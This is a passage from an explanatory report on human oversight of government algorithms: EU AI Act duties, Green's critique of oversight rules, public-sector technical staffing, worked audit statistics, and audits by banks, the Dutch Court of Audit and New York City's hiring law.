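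Many of these institutions already have competency frameworks that define the skills their staff should have. Testing those skills without AI would be a modest next step. The students also suggest keeping a record of which tasks staff delegate to AI and which skills this puts at risk, and updating it as the technology changes. Such a record would help an institution decide what to test, although it can't show whether anyone's skill has declined.

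### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law gives these institutions little reason to test how well people perform without AI. Three articles of the EU's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, address the competence of people who work with AI.

Article 4, on AI literacy, originally required providers (which supply AI systems) and deployers (which use them) to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, as the European Commission's *Article 4* records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

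The duty is weaker but still binding, and has applied in this form since 27 July 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, calls it an "obligation of means", so an organisation has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the law prescribes no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends that organisations keep records of what they do, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm.

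Even the old wording would not have protected domain expertise. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A benefits office could meet this duty by teaching all its staff how language models work, even if none of them could work out a carer's average earnings.

Article 14 comes closer, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For a benefits office, competence should surely include the ability to decide a case. But neither article mentions repeated tests or practice without the system, so an office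 might appoint a competent overseer in 2028 and never check whether she was still competent in 2035. The World Economic Forum piece on oversight proposes that the rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, which would close part of this gap.

The 2026 amendments delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the European Commission may limit the requirements of Article 14 where other EU law gives equivalent protection. Systems of a type already on the market before the deadline get a grace period as long as their design does not change significantly. The organisations that have used a system longest, and whose skills may have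 declined most, could therefore be among the last to face the new duties.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Regulators have said that a token human review does not avoid this restriction, and that the reviewer needs the authority and knowledge to reach a different decision.

### Green's case against human-oversight rules

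Green thinks that such rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. He sorted the 41 policies he surveyed into three groups and argues that each group relies on something people can't reliably do. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can satisfy them by having someone approve whatever the machine proposes. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, but people often override algorithms when they should not. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who understands the system and doesn't depend on it. In the studies Green cites, explaining an algorithm's predictions did not help people use them better, and sometimes made people trust wrong predictions more.

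Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes matters worse, because it reassures everyone. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court was concerned about the program's errors and biases but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and that letting it do so is safe only if judges can tell when it is wrong.

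Oversight rules also shift blame to more junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" rather than the technology, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some criticism, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system.

Green would make the agency justify the system before using it, in two stages. The agency first writes a report on whether an algorithm belongs in the decision. This report would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, which Green thinks governments should ban however accurate it becomes. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make decisions that need little discretion.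 If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should make it. For cases in between, the agency has to show by experiment that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that they can oversee it. Green suggests running the experiments with members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency must also plan how to monitor oversight after adoption.

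The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the agency can't use the system without approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

### Replies to Green

Green's critics can cite Allegheny County, where call workers resisted many of the tool's wrong scores. Green mentions this result but gives more weight to studies that suggest the opposite. The workers had the information and experience to question a score, so their success suggests that oversight can work under the right conditions. This is compatible with Green's proposal, which would only require an agency to prove that its own conditions are good enough.

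Gaube and colleagues also accept much of Green's diagnosis, including that oversight fails easily, that it may sometimes be impossible, and that bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think organisations can often solve these problems by appointing and training particular people and by adding staff who monitor the whole system and enforce legal requirements. Green uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, so he would probably call this extra work institutional oversight. Green and Gaube's team therefore disagree less than it seems, and mostly about whether an organisation can rely on people to correct individual outputs.

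That depends on what the overseer is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement to get a better result than either alone. Green presents strong evidence against expecting people to achieve the last of these, and fairly strong evidence against relying on them to detect errors. His evidence is less relevant to taking over, the task that rehearsals and unaided practice would help with most. Some of it is also open to dispute. When judges detain more people than an algorithm recommends, the detention rate alone doesn't prove them wrong, because they may have weighed something that the algorithm left out.

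A more serious weakness in Green's proposal is that the experiments take place before adoption, when the professionals still have skills they learned without the system. A successful trial may be weak evidence of how well the same office will oversee the system ten years later. Green does ask agencies to keep monitoring, for instance by tracking overrides, but an override rate can't show whether staff have kept their skill. Agencies should repeat the original trial every few years with their current staff, including people who have never worked without the system, and renew the approval only if those staff pass.

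Public review also depends on expertise. A vendor could run a trial on easy cases, or compare its product with unusually tired staff, and present the good result to a council that can't judge it. The council needs someone who can tell whether a trial was sound, as well as someone at the agency who knows how to design one.

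## Technical staff in government

An agency needs technical expertise well before a council reviews its system, because the contract it signs with the vendor largely determines what anyone can examine later.

### What to ask a vendor for

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that marks claims it may have overpaid. Of its 10,000 claims, 400 are overpaid, and a vendor offers a product that is 95% accurate. A technologist would notice that a product that marked no claims would be 96% accurate, because 9,600 of the claims are not overpaid, whereas an official without technical training might be impressed by the vendor's figure. The technologist would ask how many of the 400 overpayments the product finds and how many of the claims it marks are overpaid. If it marked 500 claims, of which 200 were overpaid, it would still be 95% accurate, but it would miss half the overpayments, and 300 of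 the claims it marked would be from people who owe nothing.

She would also want the contract to give the agency:

- a trial on its own closed files, which the vendor has never seen, before it pays in full
- a copy of every recommendation as staff saw it, with the data behind it and the version of the software
- notice of every change, and the right to run a fixed set of old files through the new version
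- the formula and thresholds, with permission to show them to an outside auditor
- its data in a usable format, and the vendor's help if it switches the system off.

An agency with no technologist probably won't ask for most of this, because nobody there knows it can. If it asks after signing the contract, the vendor can refuse or charge extra.

After a system launches, technologists can rerun old files to check that the scores come out the same, which requires the formula and the original data. An in-house team with access to the code could have found the mismatched threshold that outside auditors discovered in RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Technologists can also monitor results in bulk. If the share of claims flagged rises from 5% to 8% in a week, they can find out whether the claimants or the software changed. If the agency considers withdrawing the system, they can advise on how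 far back the wrong results go and which other systems depend on it.

Technologists can do little of this if nobody consults them. Several chief digital officers in British departments told the National Audit Office that they could be excluded from advising on purchases (*Government's approach to technology suppliers*, 2025). Some heard about a project only after the department had signed the contract. Commercial teams sometimes removed requirements that specialists considered essential and counted the removal as a saving. A requirement to keep a full record of recommendations would be easy to cut, since the record costs money from the start and is useful only if something goes wrong. Departments that do this have some technical experts but don't give them enough authority.

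An agency can become stuck with a supplier, as the Home Office did with the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974. The National Audit Office cites it as an example of old systems that have become "black boxes", unattractive for other companies to take over. When the Home Office looked for another supplier to support it, none came forward, and the existing one received a new £48 million contract in 2022.

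### Four ways to employ technologists

Governments can place technologists in several ways, and most use more than one.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central digital unit | Brings scarce specialists together and can negotiate for many agencies | Knows each agency's work less well, and one political decision can close it |
| Specialists in each agency | Know its data, rules and past problems | Small agencies struggle to fill the posts |
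| Shared pool for regulators | Gives small regulators access to rare skills | Looks at a system only when a regulator asks |
| Secondment or contracting | Brings in current skills quickly | Knowledge leaves with the person, who may have a conflict of interest |

A central unit is most useful where many small buyers face a few large sellers. The *State of digital government review* (2025), by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes such a market in children's social care. Councils buy their systems from three main providers, which have little incentive to improve them, and keep each system for a median of 10 years. One council would struggle to insist on the right to test a product, but a unit negotiating for all of them might succeed. However, DSIT thinks that uneven funding and a lack of sustained backing from senior leaders limited what Britain's central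 teams achieved outside a few areas.

Specialists inside an agency are better placed to monitor a system every week. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, could explain its Carer's Allowance ranking because its own analysts had written it. Britain's environment department had no standing team for AI and data science when DSIT reviewed it, so it outsourced AI development and struggled to put the results into use. A small agency with only one technologist is as exposed as the Finnish accounting firm was when its key user left.

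A shared pool of experts suits questions that come up rarely, such as how to test a large language model. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientific experts whom national authorities can consult, though they may be charged a fee. A pool works less well for routine monitoring, because a regulator has to suspect a problem before it asks for help.

Contractors can start quickly, but they are expensive and take what they learn with them when they leave. In Britain's public sector, the average digital contractor cost £182,000 in 2023, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee, according to DSIT. Contractors may do more specialised work, so the same job may not cost three times as much. But an agency that relies on them has to pay someone to learn its systems again every few years. Secondees also leave with what they have learned, and a technologist on a two-year placement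 would see only a fifth of the life of a typical social care system.

### Staff from the companies that sell the systems

Governments often recruit technologists from companies that they buy from or regulate. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring scheme announced in December 2025, relies on corporate partners for training and recruitment. The partners will also lend the government some of their workers, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force* page. The first partners named by the OPM, the federal personnel office, included Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, all of which sell to the government. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice has recruited through fellowships and internships arranged with leading AI companies, according to the Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists*.

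US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect the finances of a company they have arranged to join. An engineer on leave from Palantir who plans to return would therefore have to stay out of decisions about Palantir's contracts. She might be the only person in the agency who knows the product's weaknesses, so the rule could exclude her expertise from the decisions where it would be most useful.

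The rule also does not cover less obvious conflicts. An engineer who has not arranged a job with the vendor may still hope for one, or may think it normal for a company to withhold its test results because her last employer did. Excluding everyone with industry experience would avoid these conflicts but would also rule out most people who have built such systems. It seems better to let secondees build software and teach colleagues, while permanent staff write the contracts and decide whether a product has passed its tests. An agency could also keep new recruits away from their former employer's products for a year or two.

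### Britain's shortage

Half of the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, compared with 22% in 2019, according to DSIT. Existing staff or contractors fill most of the posts concerned, so far fewer than half are empty. In cyber security, auditors found that one in three posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, Computer Weekly reports. Envirotec's *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector* (2025), which summarises the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), reports that 70% of departments had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills.

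Pay explains much of the government's shortage of technical staff. DSIT found that technical architects, who design how systems fit together, earned 36% less in the civil service than in the private sector, a gap of £30,000 a year. The gap was 27% for test engineers, whose skills an agency would need to check a vendor's claims, but only 10% for software developers. Average annual turnover in departments was between 6% and 15%, so hiring seems to be a bigger problem than retention. But DSIT suspects that the best performers are among those who leave, partly because managers have few ways to reward them.

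Limits on headcount make the shortage worse. Departments often find it easier to get approval for a contractor than for a permanent post, because they can include the contractor in a project's capital budget. The public sector spent £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. DSIT estimates that about £5 billion of this went on permanent staff and £14.5 billion on contractors, consultants and managed services. Only 28% of the leaders it surveyed thought their organisation could properly monitor its suppliers' performance.

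The government also has few people who specialise in buying technology. The National Audit Office found that only 15 of the about 6,000 staff in the government's commercial function managed relations with its 19 largest digital suppliers. Another 120 people with a digital focus worked at the agency that negotiates shared purchasing agreements. The auditors saw no evidence that the government had formally assessed how many people with these skills it needed.

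The government wants digital, data and cyber staff to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5% today. Mian (2026), the top official at DSIT, gave this target in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee and admitted that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The target therefore doesn't rest on an estimate of how many people the government needs to test and monitor its AI systems. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) puts the civil service at 555,000 staff at the end of 2025, so the target implies about 28,000 more specialists. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that an apprenticeship scheme is meant to supply 2,000 by 2030, about 7% of the increase.

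Better pay may help. By May 2026, 36 organisations had adopted a special pay framework for digital staff, and Mian promised further reforms later in the financial year. But in 2025 the committee doubted that DSIT's plans would close a gap that earlier attempts had failed to close, according to The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The workforce strategy meant to explain how the government will reach its target was due in June 2026, but in a July letter Mian postponed it to the third quarter of the financial year.

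### Cuts and rehiring in the United States

The White House created the US Digital Service in 2014, after outside engineers had helped repair HealthCare.gov, a health-insurance website that failed at launch. In the same year the General Services Administration (GSA) set up 18F, a team that helped agencies build and buy software. On 20 January 2025, President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the home of his administration's cost-cutting project. The GSA closed 18F at the start of March. Lambert's *How DOGE’s Modernization Mission May Have Inadvertently Undermined Federal AI Adoption* quotes an article which claims that the changes halted projects that would have improved public services. This is a critic's judgement reproduced on a blog, so it is weak evidence about the effects. But the changes show that a government can quickly lose a central unit that took a decade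 to build.

Agencies also lost many of their own specialists. More than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the federal government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The federal workforce as a whole shrank that year. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 new hires.

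By early 2026 the government was recruiting technologists again. The Tech Force aims to hire 1,000, mostly early in their careers. The OPM assesses applicants once, and agencies choose from a shared list, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). It had hired about 200 people by late May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The scheme is large by past standards, since the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year. But 1,000 recruits would replace only about one in twenty of the technologists who left in 2025.

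The best-documented example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which uses AI for tasks such as choosing which tax returns to audit. It listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, although some of the rise may reflect fuller reporting. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's chief information officer, the IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff in 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones, and had no plan for filling the gaps.

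The agency lost staff in several kinds of work needed to challenge its algorithms. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the procurement office, which handles AI contracts, lost 40% of its staff, and the research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. GAO also found that the agency's list of AI systems was incomplete, and nobody can audit or withdraw a system without knowing that the agency uses it.

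### The EU's regulators

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. The Commission set it up in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it doesn't show how many could test a model.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission opened in Seville in 2023, is closer to a shared technical pool. Its researchers help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by studying how very large platforms and search engines choose what to show people. They can give case lawyers technical evidence they couldn't produce themselves. But the centre's job doesn't include checking the software that a benefits office uses to propose debts.

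National authorities will supervise most high-risk uses of AI under the EU's AI Act. Article 70 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these authorities to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cyber security, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. They must review their needs every year, and governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether the authorities have enough money and staff. The article sets no minimum number, so a government can claim to comply with a very small team. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

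The staffing duty applies to regulators, not to the agencies that use the systems. A benefits office in a country with an excellent regulator could still sign a contract that gave it no right to test the system it bought. The regulator would then have to find any fault from outside, perhaps years later.

### Whether technologists change outcomes

Most official figures on technical staff show how many specialists a government has hired or trained, but not whether those specialists found faults that others had missed. Britain had trained 50 machine learning engineers through an intensive 12-week course by December 2025, according to the Government Digital Service. It would be useful to know which systems those engineers have tested since and what happened to the ones that failed.

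Technical staff in government have some documented results, mainly in building services. Britain's central digital unit created GOV.UK, which replaced 1,882 separate government websites within three years of its launch. This shows that a central team can complete a large project against the wishes of departments that liked having their own websites, but it is weak evidence that the same team could persuade a department to withdraw a faulty algorithm.

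Britain's purchasing agency negotiated a three-year agreement with Microsoft that was largely about discounts. According to the National Audit Office, when the two sides failed to agree a renewal in 2024, the government brought central digital specialists into the talks to seek more than a lower price. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later reported that the purchasing and digital teams had jointly secured a five-year agreement with a major global provider on better terms, but it didn't name the provider or say what the specialists had contributed.

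The National Audit Office also examined five large digital programmes. Their costs rose by more than £3 billion in total, at least 26% above the original forecasts, and their combined delays came to at least 29 years. The auditors concluded that the way the government dealt with suppliers had contributed. They didn't compare these programmes with similar ones that had more technical staff, so it is unclear how much of the £3 billion better staffing would have saved.

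The IRS chief technology officer's office suspended 10 of its 11 projects after half of its team left, which is good evidence that the projects depended on those people. It doesn't show that taxpayers were worse off, because GAO warned about risks to the agency's AI work but did not measure whether audit selection had become less accurate.

Call workers in Allegheny County apparently never discovered a fault in the county's risk scores. Finding it required someone who could examine the database queries. This is the clearest case of technical work revealing what caseworkers missed, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

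A government could get better evidence by placing technologists in agencies in stages and comparing the agencies that have them with those still waiting. The number of reported faults would be a poor measure, because an agency with good technologists will report more of them and so may look worse. Better measures would be how many contracts include a right to test, and how long a fault lasts before someone finds it. Independent auditors could estimate the second by checking old records in both groups.

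### What technologists can't judge

Suppose a technologist tests software that averages carers' earnings. She can show that it always averages over five weeks and makes no arithmetical errors, but she can't tell from the code that a particular carer works a six-week cycle, or that the law would allow an officer to average over that cycle instead. She may not even know to check the carer's work cycle, which a caseworker who has decided such claims would look for first.

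Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income to calculate welfare debts, suggests that technical expertise alone may not be enough to challenge an algorithm. A technologist who compared the averaging with the designers' instructions would have found that the software did what they wanted. Recognising that the averaging was at fault required knowledge of benefits law.

Technologists also depend on caseworkers to measure a system's errors. In another invented example, a team tests a system that makes the wrong recommendation on 100 of 1,000 files. Caseworkers first decide the correct answer for each file. If they have lost some of their skill and recognise only 50 of the 100 errors, the technologists will calculate an error rate of 5%, half the true rate. Statistical expertise cannot correct this, because the mistake is in the caseworkers' answers.

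An agency needs caseworkers and technologists to work on the same problems. When a caseworker says that several recommendations look odd, a technologist can search for similar files and find the cause. A caseworker can also help explain a jump in the results that a technologist has found, by opening twenty of the files and judging whether the claimants really owe money. The National Audit Office similarly recommends that the people who run a service work with technical and commercial specialists to decide what a contract should require.

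Current plans in Britain could strengthen government's technical staff while weakening its operational staff, such as caseworkers. All 17 main departments expect savings from workforce reforms and reductions, and most expect digital tools and AI to provide some of those savings. In its 2026 report, the National Audit Office warns of over-reliance on automated systems, lost institutional knowledge and fewer chances for recruits to learn on the job. A target for the share of digital staff would not prevent these problems. A department with 1,000 employees, 50 of them technologists, could raise that share from 5% to 6.7% by cutting 250 caseworkers and hiring no one.

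## Independent audits of algorithmic systems

A department that has cut its caseworkers may no longer be able to tell how often its software is wrong. Independent auditors can find out, but they need much of the expertise the department has lost, as well as access to its files and some means of making it act on their findings.

### An audit step by step

Suppose an audit office wants to know how often a benefits agency's software proposes debts that people don't owe. The software proposed 10,000 debts last year (all figures in this example are invented).

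The auditors first set the scope, including the standard for deciding whether a debt is wrong. The standard should be the law, because the agency's own guidance may be mistaken. Auditors who had checked British carers' debts against the Department for Work and Pensions' guidance could have spent ten years approving debts that carers didn't legally owe. They also have to choose which cases to cover. If the auditors look only at proposed debts, they won't find overpayments that the software missed.

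Auditors can't examine a system they don't know about. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit which found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. If an agency forgets a tool or chooses not to report it, auditors can't examine it.

Auditors also need access to each recommendation as staff saw it, the final decision, and the original evidence, such as payslips. They need a legal right to demand documents, since an agency under suspicion may hand over only those that help its case. Australia's Ombudsman approved Robodebt's rules in 2017 after officials had misled him.

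The auditors then draw 300 cases at random from the complete list. They should do this themselves, because an agency that picks the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones. Two auditors decide each case without seeing the recommendation, the officer's decision or each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. At an hour per decision, the first two together need 600 hours, or a little over a third of a full-time post.

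When the auditors compare their answers with the software's, they find that it was wrong in 6 of the 300 cases. This suggests an error rate of 2%, but another random sample might have contained three errors or ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the software may have proposed between 70 and 430 wrong debts last year. The auditors would need about four times as many cases to halve the width of that range. Even if they found no errors in the sample, the true rate could still be about 1%.

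### When the auditors make mistakes

The interval allows for bad luck in the sample but assumes that the auditors are always right. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases and a single auditor is wrong in a share a, and their mistakes are unrelated, then on yes-or-no questions they will disagree in a share

e(1 − a) + a(1 − e)

of cases. With perfect software and an auditor who errs 2% of the time, that comes to 2%, or 6 cases in 300. The six disagreements in the example would therefore mean very little if they came from one such auditor, because they could all be the auditor's own mistakes.

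A panel can re-examine the six cases and discard any in which the auditor was wrong, but it will miss cases in which the auditor and the software made the same mistake, because the two didn't disagree. Shared mistakes are more likely if the auditors learned the work from the same software or the same faulty manual. An audit therefore needs people with their own domain expertise, however good its statisticians are.

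A sample of 300 is also too small to answer some questions. If officers had corrected four of the six wrong recommendations, the true share they catch could be anything from 22% to 96%. Auditors can measure this share much more precisely by planting errors.

Errors may also cluster in an unusual group, such as carers with irregular pay. If this group makes up 10% of cases, a random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them. The auditors could instead take 150 cases from this group and 150 from everyone else. Suppose they find 15 errors among the carers (10%) and 2 among the others (1.3%). The combined rate, 17 in 300 or 5.7%, would overstate the overall error rate because carers are over-represented in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of all cases gives an estimate of 2.2%.

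Finally, the agency has to act on the auditors' results. It may need to refund debts outside the sample, since the 300 cases can identify at most six of the people affected. If the errors share a cause, such as a missing averaging rule, the agency can search all its files for other cases with the same cause. Most auditors can only recommend these steps, not order them.

### Internal review at US banks

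US bank regulators have had written guidance on challenging models since 2011. In its letter SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), another regulator's edition of the same text, explains these terms. Reviewers have stronger incentives to find faults when they are separate from the developers and when pay and the bank's culture support this work. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the backing of senior managers. Several of Robodebt's internal critics were competent but had no influence of this kind.

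The text also explains why a bank can't leave checking a model to the people who use it. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. By the same logic, a benefits agency under pressure to recover money would notice missed overpayments sooner than debts that people don't owe.

A review team inside a bank isn't strictly independent, because it ultimately answers to the same executives as the people who use the model. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades whose risk a new model had understated. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, although it ran on manually operated spreadsheets. The bank later found that one spreadsheet divided by a sum instead of the average its designer had intended. One failure doesn't show that internal review usually fails, and successful reviews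 seldom become public.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the principle of effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also states that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised. This is partly right, since a separate review team that knows little is no use, but it also gives banks an argument for not having a separate team.

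A public agency that copied this guidance would need to widen its scope. The new text excludes generative AI, AI agents, simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and the software the Finnish accountants depended on followed fixed rules, so the guidance would probably have exempted both. It is more useful for systems bought from vendors. A bank that can't get a vendor's code is still supposed to understand how the product works and compare its output with what actually happened.

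### The Netherlands Court of Audit

Public audit offices are further removed from the people they examine. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, these offices had few guidelines for judging whether a government used algorithms responsibly. To address this, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, published its own framework in 2021.

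The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements of the court's audit framework. The court had chosen algorithms with a large impact on people or a high risk of irresponsible use, so the six failures don't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient.

Some of the faults were ordinary weaknesses in IT management. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The more basic problem was at the identity-data office, which could not independently verify that its outsourced algorithm for judging the quality of passport photographs worked properly. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination. An individual applicant's file would not have revealed that the office depended on its vendor in this way.

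The audit tested how organisations managed their algorithms more than how often the algorithms were wrong. An agency can control access, write good contracts and check for bias, and still apply a benefit rule incorrectly. An algorithm with poor paperwork may also give accurate results. To find the error rate, auditors still have to re-decide cases.

The court also recorded that after the Social Insurance Bank switched off software that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An audit that recommends withdrawing a system should therefore check whether anyone can still do the work without it.

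The Netherlands Court of Audit depends on ministers to act on its findings. In response to its audit of government algorithms, the state secretary for digitisation promised action at once. But *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed at odds with her intentions. The court could only urge the responsible minister to intervene.

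Later reviews found similar gaps. In October 2024, the court reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them (Dutch News, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). Only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms.

The court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) then examined iTrechter, which the police use to apply profiles to data from sources such as number-plate cameras. In *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), its answers to questions from parliament, the court reported that the police gave objective reasons for the characteristics in the profiles it had examined, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage. They also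 had not assessed the system's effect on data protection, and they could not always demonstrate that it was secure, because some of its software was outdated. They plan to replace iTrechter.

In 2022 the court had criticised the police for not checking for bias in a different system, which forecast where crime would occur. This suggests that the police corrected faults one system at a time, if at all, without applying the lesson to their other systems, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the earlier audit.

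### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit every year for certain automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the people being screened.

The central calculation compares selection rates between groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 68 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, and dividing the second by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.85. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and go on using the tool.

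Missing data can change the result. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, the audit may leave them out. Suppose they were 50 men, of whom 20 advanced, and 50 women, of whom 10 advanced. Including them would lower the ratio to 0.78. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 bias audits and found that missing data could hide such breaches of the 0.8 rule. Some audits also used "test data" instead of data from the employer's real applicants.

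Even a complete audit of this kind doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. The auditor can do the calculation without knowing what makes a good nurse or accountant. This makes the audit cheap but leaves most of the tool's possible mistakes unexamined.

Many employers publish no audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. In a separate study, researchers found 14 audit reports among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They suspected that employers were withholding bad results, because a lawyer might advise that breaking the law was less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination.

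Some of these employers may have had no duty to publish. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters decide for themselves. If those recruiters in fact follow the tool, their nominal oversight has let the employer avoid an audit that might have exposed the tool's faults.

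The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller called its enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, its data and the auditor's independence. Their firm sells such audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.

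The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Few applicants would know they had grounds to complain, since rejected candidates see neither their own scores nor the other candidates.

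The department failed partly because it lacked expertise and partly because it did not make full use of the expertise available. It acknowledged that its own technical ability was limited. It had an arrangement with the city's technology office for help in evaluating tools, but National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it did not use this help consistently. Employing more specialists at the technology office would have changed little unless the department consulted them.

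The department responded that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer work with the technology office. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller, like the Dutch court, could publish its findings but not enforce them.

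The department has since announced its own division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The division, announced in September 2026, will help build cases across all the department's work, including delivery workers' pay and misleading prices, so hiring tools may get only a small share of its time. Connecticut's lighter law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission bias audits.

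### Audits of online platforms

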